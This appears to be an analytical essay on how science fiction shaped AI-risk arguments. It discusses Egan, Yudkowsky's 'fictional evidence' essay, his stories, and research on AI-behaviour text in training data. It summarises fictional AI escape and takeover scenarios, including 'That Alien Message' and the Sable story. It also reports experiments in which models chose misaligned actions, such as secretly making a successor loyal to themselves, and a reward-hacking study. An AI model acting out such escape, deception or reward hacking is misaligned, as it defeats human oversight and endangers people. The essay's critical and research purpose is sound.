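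Even if the guess is right, it gives little protection. In *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a LessWrong discussion, a participant observed that one Einstein at normal speed is already incomprehensible to most people, and asked about thousands of Einsteins thinking a thousand times faster. Machines with no new kind of intelligence could also copy themselves, share everything they learned, and match the best human in every field. In Egan's *Diaspora*, for example, the citizens think about 800 times as fast as the fleshers, so they have more than two years to plan for each of the fleshers' days. They are peaceful, but if they had wanted a war, the fleshers would not have had time to work out their plans.

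Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) supports this point. It describes an economy of uploaded humans who are no cleverer in kind than the people they came from, but who change the world very quickly because they are fast and easy to copy. Egan's principle is therefore a good argument against treating superintelligence as magic, but a poor one against worrying about it. Egan's other exception, that the old computer could not respond to events in real time, covers most of the situations in which a machine could be dangerous.

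### "Death and the Gorgon"

Before *Zendegi* appeared, io9's *Greg Egan Talks Upcoming Books And The Potential Downsides Of Artificial Intelligence* reported Egan's view that AI might not be as close as people thought, and that this might be a good thing. In an online discussion he called disaster from an unfriendly AI "immensely unlikely", and he found it "just laughable" that the institute's supporters should tell rational altruists how to spend their time and money. In 2016 he complained that Google's summary of his life included a photograph of a different Greg Egan, an engineering professor. He thought it laughable that Google would ever use AI to make sense of information on the web. That prediction was wrong, since language models, including Google's, now do this routinely.

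"Death and the Gorgon", published in *Asimov's* magazine in early 2024, satirizes the movement that grew up around the institute's ideas. Beth, a sheriff in Colorado, investigates the collapse of a mine where a company stored frozen heads. Her investigation leads to Optimized Giving, a charity concerned with the far future, which recruits dying people as assassins in return for free freezing. The charity's name and doctrines parody effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much of the work on AI risk. The story ends with a sneer at "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent", where "they" refers to computers.

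Beth's deputy, Ken, has an AI assistant called Sherlock and treats it as a friend. He goes undercover as a member of the charity while Sherlock tells him what to say. When a recruiter asks him to prove his loyalty by injecting what is supposedly a deadly virus, Sherlock says that the man he is impersonating would think it over and then do it. Ken takes the injection. Sherlock's answer is correct about the character but ignores the danger to Ken. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether a good language model would make this mistake. One thought it would warn Ken if he asked what he should do, but might well answer as Sherlock did if he asked only what the character would do. Egan meant to mock people who trust such machines too much, but a system that answers the literal question while its user dies is also a fair example of what the institute had been warning about.

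Egan's best argument in the story is about how far people can influence the future. Beth compares people who think they can control how much happiness there will be in the next trillion years to a child who hopes to beat the speed of light by twirling a rope millions of miles long. The child assumes the far end will move as soon as his hand does. Likewise, a small charity may assume that its actions will have the intended effect on people it could never foresee. This would be a strong objection even if machines could become far more intelligent than humans. The institute's answer depends on the claim that a self-improving AI would keep its original goals, so that one decision about those goals could shape everything afterwards. If the goals drifted as the machine rewrote itself, Beth's objection would hold.

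## Yudkowsky's 2007 case against fictional evidence, and the stories he went on writing

Egan mocked people who seemed to him to be living inside a science fiction story. Yudkowsky had been making a similar complaint about other people since 2003. According to Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, he gave a talk that year that named the mistake, which is to treat an invented event as if somebody had observed it. He turned the complaint into an essay in 2007 but kept writing stories, including one in a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone.

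### What is wrong with starting from a film

Yudkowsky wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. These people thought that a writer had already tried to picture the future and that it would be a waste to start again, but they did not think the films were true. Since they had not said anything false, he had to explain what was wrong with making the comparison.

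Yudkowsky began with the difference between telling a story and making a forecast. Bostrom had asked in 2002 when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly died out without warning. Such an extinction may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. If this were the only problem, a careful viewer could correct for it by assuming that heroes lose more often than they do in films.

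Yudkowsky thought that no such allowance would be enough, because a story has to be specific. He wrote a parody in which Bob Merkelthud creeps into an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A forecaster should often say "I don't know", but an author can't write that in place of the next scene, even though a character can be ignorant.

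All this detail also makes a story more believable, when it should make it less so. In the chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) described an experiment that asked business students about to fly to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, a second offered $13.90 for the flights both ways, and a third offered $7.44 for the entire trip. The last policy covered everything in the other two, but the students would pay least for it, presumably because an attack on "the entire trip" was harder to picture.

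Yudkowsky's central argument in the 2007 essay is that nearly all the evidence for a detailed idea is needed just to make it worth discussing. He measured evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. He called the world of *The Matrix*, with its people in capsules, a 100-bit proposition, so detailed that its odds before any evidence are about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, and people would be right to discuss it. Another ten bits would raise the odds to 256 to 1. Somebody who starts by asking "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" has skipped the work of gathering the first 98 bits. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, and the reasoning holds for any large number.

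A film also affects which questions people ask. *The Matrix* makes them wonder who would win a war between humans and machines, rather than how many kinds of mind a machine could have or how much might depend on how its makers set it up. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, a question that leaves out any future that hasn't appeared in a film.

Yudkowsky thought viewers treated the nuclear war that machines start in the *Terminator* films more as a case from history than as a prophecy, as if it had happened on some other planet. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the films give for the war. He had once treated fiction as history himself. Someone told him that Vinge did not seem to expect much from links between brains and computers, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very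 powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, and then wondered what he was saying, since Tunç was fictional and had never had any hardware. Vinge had chosen to write him that way, for reasons that may or may not have included his own forecast. The novel is therefore weak evidence about Vinge's opinion, and even weaker evidence about brain implants.

### Monsters and torn dresses

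"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a book published in 2008, takes an older example from the covers of pulp magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a separate evolutionary history would have no reason to desire her. Yudkowsky noted in *Mind Projection Fallacy* that the aliens never go after men in torn shirts. He doubted that the artists had reasoned that all minds want the same things. He thought they had mistaken their own attraction to the woman for a fact about her.

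He then imagined an artist defending the picture by saying that advanced aliens would notice that human skin is softer than a shell and re-engineer themselves to prefer it. Yudkowsky answered that the aliens might be able to do this, but an insect that likes shells has no reason to want to. The artist started from the picture and looked for a neutral-sounding argument that leads back to it. Yudkowsky had argued in much the same way in 1996, when he told the Extropians list that any Power would examine its goals until it arrived at the ethics he expected.

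Knowing that an assumption is false gives people only limited protection against it. The psychologists Barrett and Keil found that people who firmly believed God could be in many places at once still described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time when they retold stories about him. Other subjects did the same, though less strongly, with an imaginary computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth.

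### Whether the institute broke its own rule

Most of what Yudkowsky took from fiction is consistent with his rule against fictional evidence, though the rule is awkward for an institute whose founder found his life's work in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. The sentence that converted him came from an author's note in which Vinge gave his own opinion. Egan's mad citizen started him thinking about volition, but he used other examples to make his case for it. He got the idea of an optimization process from his own unfinished story, but readers can follow the argument without believing the story.

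If Yudkowsky's optimism in the 1990s really rested on the expectation that humanity would survive because main characters usually do, he was drawing a conclusion about the real future from what usually happens in novels, a clear case of the fallacy he described in 2007.

Wei Dai defended novels in January 2010, in *fictional evidence vs fictional insight*. He agreed that fiction provides little evidence, but thought it could provide insight. A perfect reasoner would have no use for insight because it would already have considered every possibility. People have limited time and imagination, so a story can help by bringing a possibility to mind. He listed several insights from a single work of fiction published in 1992 and said they had greatly influenced his life. One evidently concerned computer security as a defence, because a commenter later objected that no redesign of the world's computers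 would stop a superintelligence. The work may have been *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which came out that year. If so, it influenced Wei Dai much more than it influenced Yudkowsky.

Wei Dai wrote that a main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had not considered before but should give a real chance of being true. One reader, for example, had got an early idea of a machine that pursues a goal efficiently from the killer robot in the film *Terminator 2*. He kept the general idea but did not believe the plot, pointing out that a real robot would have shot its target as soon as it had a clear view, and that its masters could have sent a bomb instead. Another participant thought that a sane society would not need films for this, because people would ask directly what could happen. He called this the difference between *The Terminator* and the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose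 only goal is to make paperclips.

Yudkowsky's own arithmetic weakens the distinction between finding an idea in a story and believing it because of the story. If finding the right idea is 98 per cent of the work, somebody who says "I only got the idea from a novel" may be admitting that they relied on fiction for most of the work. This matters less if the idea is simple. The idea that somebody builds a machine more capable than people, with goals different from theirs, involves no capsules or robot armies, so it needs far fewer bits of information than *The Matrix*. Good and Turing had also reached a similar idea by thinking about what machines could do. Neither point supports a detailed account of how a machine would take over, and Yudkowsky's fiction contains several.

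### "That Alien Message"

In May 2008, seven months after the essay, Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a short story that puts the reader in the position of a superintelligence. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Some grow brighter and some dimmer, so each change is one bit of a message.

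1. The message nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits, so people arrange it as a grid. It stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks.
2. Scientists study the grid for years and are left with two theories. It might be a flat picture of objects in a space of five dimensions, or a pattern that develops by simple rules. To check that they are not just fitting theories to noise, they show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224.
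3. A second grid arrives after ten years. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and rules out the other theory. The third grid shows how the movements change. By the fifth, people can predict almost exactly what they will receive.
4. The grids turn out to be frames of a film. Humanity is living in a computer simulation, and the rather dim beings who run it are trying to teach it to say "rock".
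5. People work out how these beings think, pretend to be stupid, and obtain access to their internet. They pay one of them to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble into microscopic machines.

All this takes the aliens three days, during which half a billion years pass for the humans. The aliens never suspect anything.

Yudkowsky said the moral was that even Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence of his senses efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might not yet prefer the theory to Newton's.

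The story corrects a real mistake. There is a limit to what anybody can deduce from a finite amount of data, but people tend to assume that it is close to what a clever person would deduce. A single bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so a few million bits could in principle eliminate almost all of them. The characters also use sound methods, such as testing a theory on rows that its inventors have not seen.

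But Yudkowsky decided that the methods would work. He gave the outer universe simple laws and its inhabitants very little sense. He also gave his humans half a billion years in three of the aliens' days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster and gives them about 1,900 years for each alien second. Vinge's prisoner thought only a million times faster than his guards. At that ratio, three days would give the humans about 8,200 years, which is still plenty of time to plan but far less than half a billion.

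Readers can check the claim about the apple without the story. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, too little for any webcam to detect, so the frames would give the superintelligence no reason to prefer relativity. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's exact words, because he said only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory. But it would be doing so mainly because the theory is mathematically simple, and the apple would contribute very little. The humans' escape also depends on knowing how the aliens think, and a great many possible psychologies are consistent with physics.

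### "Three Worlds Collide"

Yudkowsky (2009) published his next major story, the novella *Three Worlds Collide*, in January of that year. He wrote in the preface that it was meant to illustrate some points about the nature of ethics. In the story, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and consider this the essence of goodness. The Super Happy People are much more powerful than humans and do not suffer. Horrified by the suffering of the other two species, they propose to alter both to end it. The novella has two endings. In one, humanity accepts. In the other, which Yudkowsky labelled the "True Ending", the crew blow up a star, killing 15 billion people, to stop the Super Happy People from reaching the rest of humanity.

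One reader agreed with Yudkowsky more after reading the story and took this as a sign of manipulation. Hanson had a similar worry. He argued that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can steer readers by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. He preferred to read philosophers, whose arguments are easier to inspect.

Yudkowsky replied in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* that fiction can communicate experience, which can be a valid form of moral argument. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* makes its readers feel what it is like for a slave to lose a husband or a child. He argued that if morality depends partly on sympathy, a reader who turns against slavery for this reason has not been tricked. He also thought that abstract arguments are easier to abuse, because it is easier to claim that slavery is good for the slave than to write a believable story in which it is.

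He admitted that this defence depends on slaves having had inner experience. If they had none, the novel would have deceived everyone it moved, so its moral force rests on a fact that it cannot establish. He also gave a case where sympathy misleads. In 2007 he had asked whether it would be better to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Stuart Armstrong, a member of SL4, argued against the torture with a story about the victim. Yudkowsky answered that the proper reply was one story for every speck, and tried to send the list a message that repeated "DUST SPECK" for about a thousand lines, but the mailing software stopped it.

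*Three Worlds Collide* was less persuasive than Hanson had feared. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions was to prefer the ending in which humanity accepts the aliens' terms, though Yudkowsky had not made it easy to prefer. One reader complained that that ending was a dull account of how horrible everybody found the future, while the "True Ending" was longer and had all the clever twists. Another asked why escaping the aliens was worth 15 billion lives but not the destruction of the Earth, and found no argument in the story for drawing the line there.

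The story does make very different values imaginable. The Babyeaters understand what humans object to and are not confused about anything. A reader who can picture them will find it easier to believe that a machine might be intelligent without sharing human values, though only an argument can show that such machines are possible.

Yudkowsky still applied his rule to stories about the future. He wrote that "you simply can't have a story that's a rational projection", because a story must be definite where an honest forecaster would be uncertain. He was unsure whether to publish longer fiction of this kind, since warning readers about the fallacy does not stop them from committing it.

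### A crossover and an extinction

"The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover", also from 2009, was unlikely to mislead anybody about the future. Yudkowsky meant it as deranged fun and was surprised when it turned philosophical. It combines Vinge's galaxy with Egan's simulated worlds. Ravna, a librarian from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, is sure that anyone who keeps breaking out of one simulation into the next must reach real physics after a finite number of steps. A reader pointed out that a program could get round this by creating each outer level only when somebody broke into it. Real physics would still exist, but the escaper could keep going for ever without reaching it, and could never tell whether her current level had been created a minute earlier.

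Ravna is imaginary, but her claim is about what computers can do, so a reader could refute it without disputing the plot. The story is therefore a reasonable way to pose a puzzle, but it provides no evidence about whether anyone lives in a simulation.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is much harder to reconcile with the 2007 argument. The book is non-fiction, but the second of its three parts tells the story of an invented AI called Sable, which escapes its developers' control and eventually destroys humanity. This is close to the kind of fiction Yudkowsky hesitated to publish in 2009. With the magazine covers still in mind, Yudkowsky and Soares use *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the book's website, to warn readers against thinking of AI either as a human or as a mere machine.

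Yudkowsky's chapter on errors of judgement shows how little Sable's story can prove. He wrote that people overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90 per cent likely, will all occur, and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10 per cent likely, will occur. If the events are independent, the two chances are 48 and 52 per cent. Every step of a plot has to happen, so a plot with twenty independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, would come true only 12 per cent of the time. Human extinction is more like the second case, since there might be several ways for it to happen.

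Finding a step in Sable's plan that wouldn't work therefore does little to weaken the book's conclusion. By the same reasoning, the plan does little to support it. The plan helps readers who can't imagine how a program without hands could hurt anyone, as Good's scenario about the machine that chose its own operators did in 1970. Yudkowsky and Soares still need to show that there are many such routes and that they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, they would all fail if machines never had goals that required acting against people.

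### "It is only science fiction"

Critics have often tried to dismiss worries about AI by tracing them to science fiction. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) is a scholarly version of this argument. It argues that generations of engineers took ideas from Asimov, Clarke, Gibson and others, and that fiction can "sweeten" an idea until people stop considering the alternatives. Grba allows that science fiction may supply metaphors for thought experiments but denies that it can provide valid forecasts, because its writers produce drama for a popular audience. Yudkowsky had said almost the same thing in 2007.

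Grba also rejects Bostrom's scenarios, because he sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom did not say that it would. In the theory of instrumental convergence, a machine seeks control as a means to whatever goal it has. Grba's objection would work well against a film in which robots want to rule the world for its own sake, which suggests that films can shape critics' arguments too.

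The institute's circle has also faced the opposite complaint, that it dismisses fiction. In January 2008, three months after Yudkowsky's essay, *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) relayed a reader's observation that "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future, and applied it to Yudkowsky by name. This exaggerated his position, as his defence of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* showed a year later.

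Charles Stross blames rich readers in the technology industry for mistaking their teenage entertainment for a set of plans. In 2023 he said that writers invent a terrible machine because it makes a good setting for a detective story, not because they want investors to spend billions on building it. His criticism fits Yudkowsky in 1999 rather well, when he was planning the institute to hurry superintelligence, but it fits the institute's later work less well, since by then he was urging people not to build it. Stross could answer that the fear of a godlike machine comes from the same books as the hope for one, but this would not show that the fear is mistaken.

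The usual reply to all these critics is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, and that assuming otherwise is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. But in *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky pointed out that origins often matter. People trust Deep Blue's moves, for example, because they know how it chooses them. If a belief came from an unreliable source and nothing else supports it, its origin is a good reason to give it up. He also warned that people can easily go on believing what they learned from a source they have since rejected. The institute can therefore use the reply only for claims that it can defend without the stories.

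### Stories as training data

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which includes film plots, novels and essays about AI risk, so stories about hostile machines might directly influence real ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a model that has read a description of how some assistant behaves can start behaving that way itself, without having seen any examples. If internet text portrays powerful AI as something that tends to turn against people, a model playing the part of a powerful AI might do the same. The paper cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues, who found that training a model on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) made it more inclined to reward hack.

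Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They compared four language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile characters such as HAL 9000, replacing about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus many machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. For one model, these described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, AIs behaving well. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries.

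The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the assistant has to design its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's values instead of its developers'. The added documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

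| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. The third is less alarming than it looks, because a model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 51 per cent does not show a preference for it. The extra documents also made no difference on the situations held back. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours on a powerful chip, so some of the six-point rise could be due to chance.

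Developers train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them, and Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same version of this process. After it, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra accounts of bad behaviour also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, perhaps because further training can more easily correct a clearly learned habit. But the harm lasted when the researchers added such accounts only near the end of the initial training.

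These results do not show what fiction does on its own, since the documents filtered out and the documents added both included news and research as well as stories. The models were also small, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well during a long task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* had proposed filtering out "AI doom" material, while warning that this might make models less useful for safety research. But the experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that adding good examples is a better remedy, since it worked much better than filtering, though it lowered scores on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points. For some of their other experiments, they used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, which a group called Hyperstition had collected for them.
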